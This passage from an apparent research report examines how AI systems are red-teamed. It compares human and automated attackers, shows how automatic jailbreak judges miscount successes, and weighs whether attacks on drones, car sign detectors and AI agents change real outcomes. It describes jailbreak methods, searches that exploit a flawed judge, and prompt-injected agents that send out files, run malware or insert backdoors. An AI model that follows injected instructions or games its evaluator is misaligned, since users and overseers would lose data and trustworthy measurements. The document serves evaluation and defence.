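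The same measure can show how much of an unfamiliar attack a collection covers. He and colleagues applied it to ChatInject, one of the three test attacks, which imitates the formatting that separates messages in a chat. On Qwen, PIPETTE-Red's collection reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run.

This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. The three collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled attacks, and a language model classified techniques as the same or different. A direct test would train one model on a large collection and another on a copy of equal size in which varied attacks replace the repeated techniques.

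The study shows why it matters what "new" means. PISmith found thousands of new wordings, but they seem to have covered few routes. PIPETTE-Red found more routes, but they all exploited the same known weakness, that agents follow instructions in text they should only read. The program that beat KataGo comes closer to finding a new class of weakness, because it exposed a blind spot in a system that played Go better than any human.

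### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies count people. Mulla and colleagues scored each user separately, which made programs look better, while *The Attacker Moves Second* combined the results of hundreds of contestants, which made people look better. The results are more similar when both studies are counted the same way. Individually, automated users beat manual users on Crucible, and the search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario. Collectively, manual users solved 28 of Crucible's 30 puzzles, and contestants broke all 29 scenarios.

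A program also does best when its goal lets it check each attempt easily and reliably, such as by looking for a flag. It can then keep trying long after a person would have given up, as the script did with its 614 attempts. If the goal is to find anything about the shop's assistant that would upset a customer, the program has no flag to look for, but a person who knows the shop may still recognise a problem.

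However, none of these comparisons tested such an open-ended goal. Even the scenarios in which people did best specified the action that the agent had to take. The claim that people are better at open-ended testing is plausible, but it rests mainly on the argument from context and on practitioners' experience. Nobody has tested it by comparing people directly with a program.

A clear answer also doesn't guarantee that a program will do well. Every AIRTBench puzzle had a flag, yet agents did poorly on several kinds of puzzle. A flag shows when an attack has succeeded but not whether a failed attempt came close. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* had the same problem, so a language model guided it by scoring its failed attempts from 1 to 10.

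The studies were also done at different times. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used a 2025 model with no special training as an attacker. GPT-Red, which had that training and could practise on its targets, later did far better than human contestants. The 2025 results are therefore no longer a reliable guide to how the best programs compare with people on well-defined goals.

### What a fair test would hold equal

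A fair test would start with systems that neither side had seen. People and programs would get the same description of each system, the same access to it and the same freedom to hold long conversations. Several other conditions would have to match:

- The budget. A program can make 800 queries while a person is still reading the instructions, so equal numbers of attempts would favour people and equal hours would favour programs. Giving each side the same amount of money and the same deadline would be closer to the choice that an organisation faces.
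- The number of independent tries. Ten experts should face ten separate runs of the program, not one.
- The choice of method. The organisers should assign testers at random to work by hand or with tools, so that the best testers or the hardest targets do not all end up in one group. Programs working alone would form a third group.
- The judge. Whoever scores the attacks should not know which side produced them. Zhang and colleagues note that red teaming has no standard definition of success, so the organisers would have to agree on one beforehand.

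Some of the systems should come with a description of their purpose but no list of forbidden outcomes. This would test whether the machines or the experts can recognise a problem that nobody has written down.

The score should count distinct weaknesses, treating all the attacks that one fix would stop as a single finding. The organisers could then compare the experts' list with the program's. Suppose the experts find 20 weaknesses and the program finds 30, with 12 on both lists, for a combined total of 38. The program found 60% of the experts' weaknesses (12 of 20). If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses in the systems, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 in total, including about 12 that neither found.

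Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the two sides find weaknesses independently. But both tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what they missed too low.

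## Can an automatic verdict on an attack be trusted?

A comparison of the weaknesses that people and programs find is valid only if the attacks behind them really succeeded. When a program makes 10,000 attempts overnight, nobody can read them all, so an automatic judge has to identify the ones that worked. Its mistakes can add weaknesses that do not exist and hide real ones.

### Four kinds of judge

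| Judge | What it checks | How it can report a false success | How it can miss a real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Whether the reply contains a phrase of refusal | The reply is nonsense or off topic but does not refuse | The model apologises and then complies |
| Trained classifier | How closely the reply resembles examples that people labelled harmful | The reply sounds alarming but contains nothing useful | The harmful content takes a form that was rare in the examples, such as a story |
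| Language model with a rubric | Written questions about the reply, such as how specific it is | The reply is detailed and convincing but wrong | Harmless text surrounds the harmful content |
| State check | Whether the system's records show the forbidden action | An earlier attempt had already changed the record | The harm happens somewhere the check does not look |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied the first three kinds to eight jailbreak methods, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. One method translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword rule, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 repeated the request in English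 without refusing or answering it.

The classifier sometimes counted fewer successes than the language model. In 150 tests of a method that hides the request in a story, the classifier found none and the language model found 56. The study has no human labels for these replies, so it cannot show which judge was right.

### When real successes are rare

As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 10,000 attempts truly succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures.

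| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real failures | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 244 attempts as successes, but only 45 of them (18%) are real. The reported success rate is 2.4%, almost five times the true rate of 0.5%. The judge is still right about 98% of the attempts. A judge that labeled every attempt a failure would be right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when successes are rare.

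If 5,000 of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 4,600 successes, of which 4,500 (98%) were real. A judge that works well on a weak model can therefore become unreliable once its developers improve it. In this example, the reported success rate would stay near 2% even if the developers stopped every attack.

### How well judges agree with people

An early study had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent. They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that measures whether a reply would be useful to the attacker. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

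(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*)/2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

The researchers paid five people to rate replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and compared nine automatic judges with the median ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, one judge, a keyword rule, scored replies 0.484 too high on average, while another, StrongREJECT, scored them 0.012 too high. The keyword rule also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

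Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tried them on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that only checks for refusals will therefore give high scores to some attacks that produce useless answers.

Three studies tested the same widely used classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, and got very different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that it agreed with people on 90% of 596 replies, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found 88% agreement on a set of 400. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracies as low as 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful requests, and at most 58% on another's. Half the replies in that test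 were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, and that judge had already misclassified every harmless reply that remained. The "coin flip" in their title therefore describes performance on hard cases, not on all attempts in a test.

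Those hard cases still matter, because flagged replies are what a reported success rate counts. According to the study's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that the least harmful ratings were the most common.)

Mu's results are more encouraging. The best of the six judges in that study, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of replies and 95.2% of another, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers assembled only the first set. Even so, a judge that miscounted 3.9% of failed attacks would add 388 false successes to the 50 real ones in the invented test.

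Judges can also make success rates too low by missing harmful replies. Gao tested three small language models as judges, and they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though Gao did not tune their instructions and larger models may do better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of 100 examples. The experts' own agreement was 95%, so some of GPT-4's disagreement with them comes from cases that are unclear even to people.

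### Why the number of tries matters

An attack that works on 2% of tries will succeed at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reports could therefore correctly give its success rate as either 2% or 87%. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how many tries each goal received and whether the rate is the share of tries that succeeded or the share of goals achieved at least once.

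A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose an attack never works, and the judge marks 2% of failures as successes at random. After 100 tries at each goal, the attack will appear to have achieved about 87% of the goals.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one reply to each request, none of their three judges classified any attempt as a success. With 100 replies to each, the keyword rule found a success on every request and the language model judge on half of them. Llama 2 may sometimes have given a harmful answer after first refusing, but the replies also included incoherent and irrelevant text. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the successes were real.

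Some newer measures specify the number of tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios that resist the first *k* attempts by an adaptive attacker. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, measures how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. For example, an agent that resists an attack in nine out of ten runs scores 90% for one run. Its score for five runs is 50%, because 126 of the 252 possible sets of five runs include the failure.

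### Searches that exploit the judge

A search algorithm keeps prompts that earn high scores, including those the judge has scored wrongly. In the shop test, for example, the judge might not have the real discount code and might rate each reply by how much it seems to reveal. A prompt that gets the assistant to invent a plausible code could then score nine out of ten, while one that gets it to reveal the first letter of the real code scores four. The search would drop the second prompt and write more versions of the first, and by morning it would have hundreds of high-scoring prompts that produce fake codes.

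If the judge's mistakes are easier to find than real weaknesses, the search will tend to find the mistakes, even if nobody designed it to deceive the judge. Something similar happened when the first program trained to beat KataGo won by exploiting the scoring rules of computer Go.

An attack can mislead an automatic judge by making many attempts and keeping the one that scores best. Schwinn and colleagues tested a method called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores highest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people rated harmful.

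Human raters did not find the replies more harmful as the searches went on. But they rated only the flagged replies, so the searches might still have turned more refusals into harmful answers, even if those answers were no worse than earlier ones.

Using one judge to guide the search and another to score the result should help only if the two make different mistakes. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, choosing the best reply with a separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. The scorer and the final judge had learned from similar data, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that several judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. Dreadnode's reported 85% success rate against Llama Scout was even less protected from such mistakes, because one model both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

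Defenders can also exploit a judge. Gao added harmless text around harmful replies without changing their content, which reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct verdicts by small language models used as judges, depending on the model. The HarmBench classifier was much less affected by these changes, but a gradient search using its weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. A developer who trains a model to score well with a judge could therefore end up with a model that gives harmful answers the judge classifies as harmless.

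### When success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each does so accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared a new attack's 89% success rate with 31% for an older gradient search. The new attack generated 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and kept the one that scored highest, while the older attack generated only one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. They liken the comparison to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

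One study tested repetition without a jailbreak by sending each plain request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the model set to give more random replies. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so their rates are not exactly comparable, but anyone who presents a new jailbreak should show that it beats plain repetition.

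Changing the number of tries each attack method gets can reverse their ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that rewrites requests got up to 25 replies per request while the story method got one, and rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When both got up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

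The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

The judge can also be less accurate on one system than on another. Even equal accuracy is not enough. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each of two chatbots and that the judge is 80% accurate on both:

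| | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Chatbot B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Chatbot B looks less secure only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case, a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of refusing for a harmful answer but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and, where appropriate, each attack.

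### What better verdicts cost

For AI agents, a tester can often check what the agent did instead of interpreting what it wrote. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a program confirms that the agent took the action the attacker chose. Running such a check takes almost no compute, but someone has to write one for each goal and reset the system between attempts. A check also covers only what its author anticipated. If the shop's judge searches for the discount code, it will miss a reply that spells the code backwards. Bad advice to a customer may leave no record to check.

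People can judge outcomes that are harder to check automatically. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), reviewers read the transcripts of all 1,200 test runs, each started in a fresh copy of the system. One attack tried to make an agent add a backdoor to software, and it counted as successful only if the agent also sent the altered code to the company's internal repository. The reviewers also recorded whether the agent warned its user. At three minutes per transcript, reading them all would take 60 hours.

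Testers can also correct a success rate for the judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978. If *R* is the reported success rate, *C* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *F* the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

true success rate = (*R* − *F*)/(*C* − *F*).

In the invented test, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 50 successes in 10,000 attempts.

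However, people have to label a sample of replies to estimate *C* and *F*. Lee and colleagues show that about 200 labels can be enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may separate a strong attack from a weak one, but it is far too wide to measure a success rate of 0.5%. Suppose people label 200 failed attempts and find that the judge wrongly flagged four. The estimate of *F* is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the corrected number of successes could be anywhere from zero to about 200. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that collecting more automatic verdicts cannot remove this uncertainty.

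Gao suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct in a labelled sample. This can leave the rate far too high if successes are more common in the sample than in the test. In a sample where half the attempts had succeeded, 98% of the invented judge's flags would be correct, so the correction would reduce 244 reported successes only to 239.

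When successes are rare, it is usually better to have experts review the flagged attempts, starting with those that could do the most harm. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to label 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 each. At that price, reviewing the 244 flagged attempts would cost about $450 and labelling all 10,000 would cost about $18,400, though specialists would charge more than general labellers. Their automatic scorer could evaluate a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests for less than $1.

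Reviewing flagged attempts cannot recover the five successes the judge missed. Even if experts also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged attempts, they would have less than a one in four chance of finding any of the five. A more sensitive judge might catch 49 of the 50 successes but wrongly flag 6% of failures, leaving 646 attempts to review at a cost of about $1,200. That could be worthwhile for a team looking for weaknesses to fix. A team that wants to publish a success rate without reviewing every flag should choose a judge that rarely flags failures.

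## Does a weakness in the model change the mission's outcome?

Even when a judge correctly finds that an attack fooled the model, the attack may not have changed anything the system's owner cares about. To find out, a tester has to measure both the model's error and what the system then does. Few published studies measure both, and the best of them test drones, cars and AI agents. The effect on the mission depends a lot on whether the attacker has to succeed every time or only once.

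### A pattern that has to work in every frame

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) is a study of this problem for RAND, a US research organisation. It describes a hypothetical military that uses cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic to look for an enemy's valuable equipment. AI systems filter the data, and people check anything the systems report.

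To test the camera, the researchers drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from heights up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep and ran the video through three detectors. The attacker had white-box access to all three detectors.

When the researchers added the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed patterns worked only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. At 100 feet, they made two of the detectors treat the Jeep as two separate objects. Military aircraft often film from much farther away, and the researchers estimate that from that distance a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which no vehicle could carry.

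Video also gives the detector many chances to spot a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still detect it about once every 3.3 seconds. They think well-designed software could follow the vehicle from those detections.

That figure assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are unrelated, as the researchers note. In practice, a pattern that works from one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes. If the pattern either worked or failed for ten seconds at a time, with a 99% chance of working in each period, the vehicle would have about a 55% chance of spending ten minutes crossing the camera's view undetected. The average share of hidden frames is 99% in both cases, so a commander cannot tell from that number alone whether the vehicle will get through.

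The Jeep experiment was also a rough test. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues describe how the printed patterns performed but do not give detection rates with and without them.

In a separate experiment on small pictures of ten kinds of object, attacks sharply reduced a classifier's accuracy even when the attacker had no access to it. The classifier was right 73% of the time without an attack, 8% when the attacker had a copy of it, and 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Such simple pictures are easy to collect, so an attacker could build a close substitute for the classifier. An attacker might not be able to do this for a military detector.

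### Stop signs and braking distance

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a self-driving car run them. They printed altered signs at full size and filmed them from a road, from 45 to 4 metres away, to measure how often each detector missed the sign at each distance.

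The researchers then used those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a complete driving system, including software that tracks objects, plans the car's movements and controls its brakes. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

| Detector | Frames in which it missed the altered sign | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
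| YOLO v3, two attacks | 53.1% and 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks worked best at long distances, where missing the sign mattered least because the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames under one of the attacks. The tracking software deletes an object only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row, so the software was still tracking the sign when the car had to brake.

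The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect on YOLO v2. The detector could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, but the average counts misses at that range as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, by which point a car travelling at 25 mph should already be braking.

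Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. They concentrated on the distances at which a missed sign could stop the car from braking in time. They also corrected an assumption about how large the sign appears. If a sign of width *L* is at distance *D* from a camera with focal length *f*, its width in the image is

*s* = *Lf*/*D*.

A car approaching a sign at constant speed records many frames in which the sign appears small and only a few in which it appears large. The number of frames at each image size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if every size were equally common.

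The redesigned attack hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames on average, compared with 71.2% for the original attack on YOLO v2. The original attack caused no violations, but under the redesigned one the car ran the sign in 80% of trials at 30 mph and in every trial at 35 mph. A tester who ranked the attacks by their average success against the detector would therefore have ranked the original attack higher.

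The original attacks sometimes caused violations too. A car's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is how hard it brakes. At 35 mph this is about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²). In simulations with gentler braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. The detector made the same errors, but the car had to start braking farther from the sign, while the sign was still hidden.

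The researchers also tested two patterned T-shirts that hide a pedestrian from the car. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with an earlier design and 82% with their own. They did not compare either shirt with an ordinary one, so the results do not show how many of the collisions the patterns caused.

Ten runs per speed are too few to rule out rare failures. If an attack caused violations 26% of the time, ten runs would still show none about 5% of the time. The simulation may also have made the tracker look too reliable, because the researchers dropped detections at random from frame to frame. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, it has only a 5% chance of missing any given six in a row. On a real road, consecutive frames look much alike, so long runs of misses could be far more common.

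### Cars that remember a sign

Some of the same researchers later tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four car models. The manufacturers do not publish their detectors, so the researchers designed the attacks on public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

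Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, so the other two must have worked every time. The average success rate in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%.

An average across cars is therefore a poor guide to any one owner's risk. Most of the attacks had no effect on most of the cars, but an attack reliably hid a sign from the vulnerable model. The result is compatible with *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which describes altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car.

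Wang and colleagues think that a form of memory explains much of the gap. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

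Suppose the car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability *q*. Then

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability *qⁿ*;
- an attack that creates a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*, the usual formula for repeated attempts.

A car that remembers each sign it detects is less vulnerable to attacks that hide signs, which must work at every chance, but more vulnerable to false signs, which need to fool the detector only once. With 20 chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall only 12% of the time, while a false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time at each one succeeds 88% of the time.

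When the researchers accounted for memory in earlier results, some hiding attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access. The road tests measured whether the car displayed the sign, so these results don't establish an effect on driving. An attentive driver might stop even if the car didn't display the sign.

### When other parts make an error worse

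Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining different kinds of sensors, because a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But the software that combines the sensors can also turn a small error into a serious one, even without an attack. Their example is an Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software then reclassified the object at least six times, each time discarding the record of the object's earlier movements. When it had no specific label for the object, it treated the object as stationary. The car therefore could not predict that the woman would cross its path.

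A test that checked only whether the sensors had detected an object would have missed this problem. Making such a system repeatedly change a pedestrian's label could be enough for an attacker to cause a collision, even if the sensors still detected her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

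A simple vote among the sensors might not have helped, since two of the three failed to identify the woman. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software should keep a record of the objects around it and match each new detection to that record, whatever its current label. The forest agency's software would then keep a moving object on the map even if the detector labeled it a truck in one frame and a shed in the next.

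### Easier ways to get the same result

A model's weakness may matter little if an enemy can cause the same failure more easily in another way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with software that identifies speakers from Mandarin recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Quieter signal | 75% |
| Specially calculated noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
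| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The calculated noise was the only adversarial example, and two cruder changes did more damage. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers had calculated the noise to fool a different kind of software, speech-to-text. Such noise can fool that software almost perfectly, but it requires white-box access, and in their tests it stopped working when they sent the recording over the air.

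*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker who already has access to a computer network will often find it more practical to break into the part of the system that runs the AI than to calculate a misleading input. A red team that tests only adversarial examples may correctly report that they have little effect on the mission, but the mission could still be easy to disrupt.

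Defenders can sometimes repair a model quickly. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, placing radar reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. However, defenders first have to notice the attack, and a successfully hidden vehicle produces no detection to alert them.

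The RAND study covered only attempts to hide. An enemy could also use decoys to produce false alarms until the people checking them fell behind or stopped trusting the system. Camera footage that gives a detector many chances to find a real vehicle also gives it many chances to report a false one.

### Agents that need to fail only once

A car that misses a sign in one camera frame can see it in the next, but an AI agent can't take back a password it has sent to a stranger. January 2025 tests by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, show that a low attack success rate can greatly understate the risk.

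The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace. CAISI's staff added several more harmful tasks to it, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending out all of a user's cloud files, and they frequently got the agent to carry out these tasks.

The agent seemed fairly safe when testers used existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded only 11% of the time. Staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks for practice and the rest for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other environments without being adapted to them.

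Success rates also varied widely among the five harmful tasks, which averaged 57%. The agent rarely completed the task of stealing files and demanding a ransom, but CAISI warns that the harm would be serious enough to justify a defence. It often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker do almost anything the user could.

Even against the most resistant model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. If an attacker sent one email containing malicious instructions to each of 1,000 employees whose agents failed at that rate, about five agents would follow them. A polished attack might succeed more often, since the contest's attempts included many unfinished ideas, but a company's mail filter might block most of the emails after the first few.

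CAISI later reported that attacks developed against the more resistant models in that contest were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model available. CAISI also found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models. In some cases, agents using DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

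The contest continued through 2026 with scenarios that target irreversible actions, such as destroying data or making unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Even these scenarios do not measure the loss to an organisation, which might be able to restore the data from a backup or have its bank stop the payment.

### Partial progress and completed harm

Hijacking an agent often takes several steps, and the attack can fail at any of them. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) measure how far each attack gets. Their program, TrajRed, takes a harmful goal and a sequence of actions that would achieve it. If the sequence has *K* steps and the agent completes the first *M* in order, even with other actions in between, the progress score is *M*/*K*.

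TrajRed uses this score, which can differ between failed attacks, to train a language model to write better attacks. The researchers tested the trained attacker on AgentDojo, mainly against a small model, Qwen3-4B.

| AgentDojo environment | Took the first step | Average progress | Completed the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 86.5% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Travel | 54.2% | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| Banking | 41.4% | 40.6% | 29.3% |
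| Workspace | 51.6% | 18.1% | 16.9% |

In Workspace, about half of the attacks got the agent to take the first step, but only about one in six succeeded. A developer could use this difference to decide where to add a check. For example, requiring approval for the second step might stop most attacks while interrupting the user less often than checking every action would.

However, the progress score does not always measure an attack's influence. In one example, the attacker wanted the agent to copy every Slack channel's messages to an outside website. The agent completed five of the six steps, for a score of 0.833, but never posted anything to the website. The user had asked it to find the channel with the fewest messages, so it had to list and read the channels anyway. An agent that ignored the attack could have earned the same score.

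The same thing may have happened in the travel environment, where three different prewritten attacks never succeeded but all had an average progress of exactly 14.3%. The researchers could check by scoring the agent on the same tasks with no attack and subtracting the result. The score can also be too low, because an agent may reach the harmful goal by a route that nobody wrote down. One rival attack program completed 19.0% of its goals in the travel environment, but its average progress was only 11.9%.

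A low success rate can also mean that an agent is bad at its job.

| Target model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.7% | 18.7% |

The smallest model almost never completed a harmful goal, but it rarely completed other tasks either. A company that tested this agent and then switched to a more capable model could see more harmful goals completed. Capability explains only part of the difference, since the largest model was nearly as useful as the middle one but completed fewer than half as many harmful goals.

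Zhu and Yang also tested defences, including their own, TrajGuard. It uses a language model to check incoming text and proposed actions against a record of past attacks.

| Defence | Harmful goals completed under TrajRed's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Prompt reminder | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Prompt injection detector | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 52.7% |

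(The study gives both 30.8% and 54.0% for Qwen3-4B's ordinary performance, so the differences between defences are more informative than the levels.)

The detector stopped most attacks but cut the agent's ordinary work by about half. If attacks are rare, such a defence could harm the mission more than the attacks would. TrajGuard did much better, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against it. It also ends the agent's run when it blocks something, leaving the user's task unfinished. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from paying bills might succeed by planting text that TrajGuard flags as an attack. The researchers measured the agent's ordinary performance only when there were no attacks, so their results do not show how much work would be lost this way.

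### What absorbs an error and what amplifies it

The same feature can protect a system in one situation and expose it in another.

| Feature | When it absorbs an error | When it amplifies an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | It keeps an object on the map through a few missed frames | It ignores an object until the detector has seen it several times in a row |
| Memory | A sign stays in memory after the car has seen it once | A false sign stays in memory too |
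| Time to react | The model recovers while the car can still stop | The car has to act while the error lasts |
| Several sensors | The sensors fail for different reasons | The software discards useful data when they disagree |
| Human review | A person sees the original images as well as the alerts | False alarms take up the reviewer's time |
| Permissions | The agent needs approval, or someone can undo its action | One mistaken action sends money or runs a program |

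Testers can combine these effects in a simple formula. Let *e*₁ be the probability of a model error under attack and *e*₀ the probability without one. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the mission fails after an error and *f*₀ the probability that it fails anyway. If the attack affects the mission only by causing that error, it raises the mission's failure rate by

(*e*₁ − *e*₀) × (*f*₁ − *f*₀).

In the forest agency's first example, the tarpaulin raised the detector's miss rate from 10% to 80%. With no other safeguard, every missed truck escaped, so the mission effect was 0.7 × 1, or 70 percentage points. With the heat camera, only 30% of missed trucks escaped, which reduced the effect to 21 points. A large rise in the error rate matters little when an error barely changes the chance of failure. But if a payment agent loses the money every time an attack fools it, raising its error rate from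 zero to 2% also raises its failure rate by two points.

The formula fails when an attack affects more than one part of the system, as the thicker tarpaulin did. Multiplying the original numbers would have given a much smaller effect than the tarpaulin actually had.

### The data an owner would need

Most laboratory tests measure only the model's error rate under attack. To estimate the mission effect, the forest agency would need four more kinds of data:

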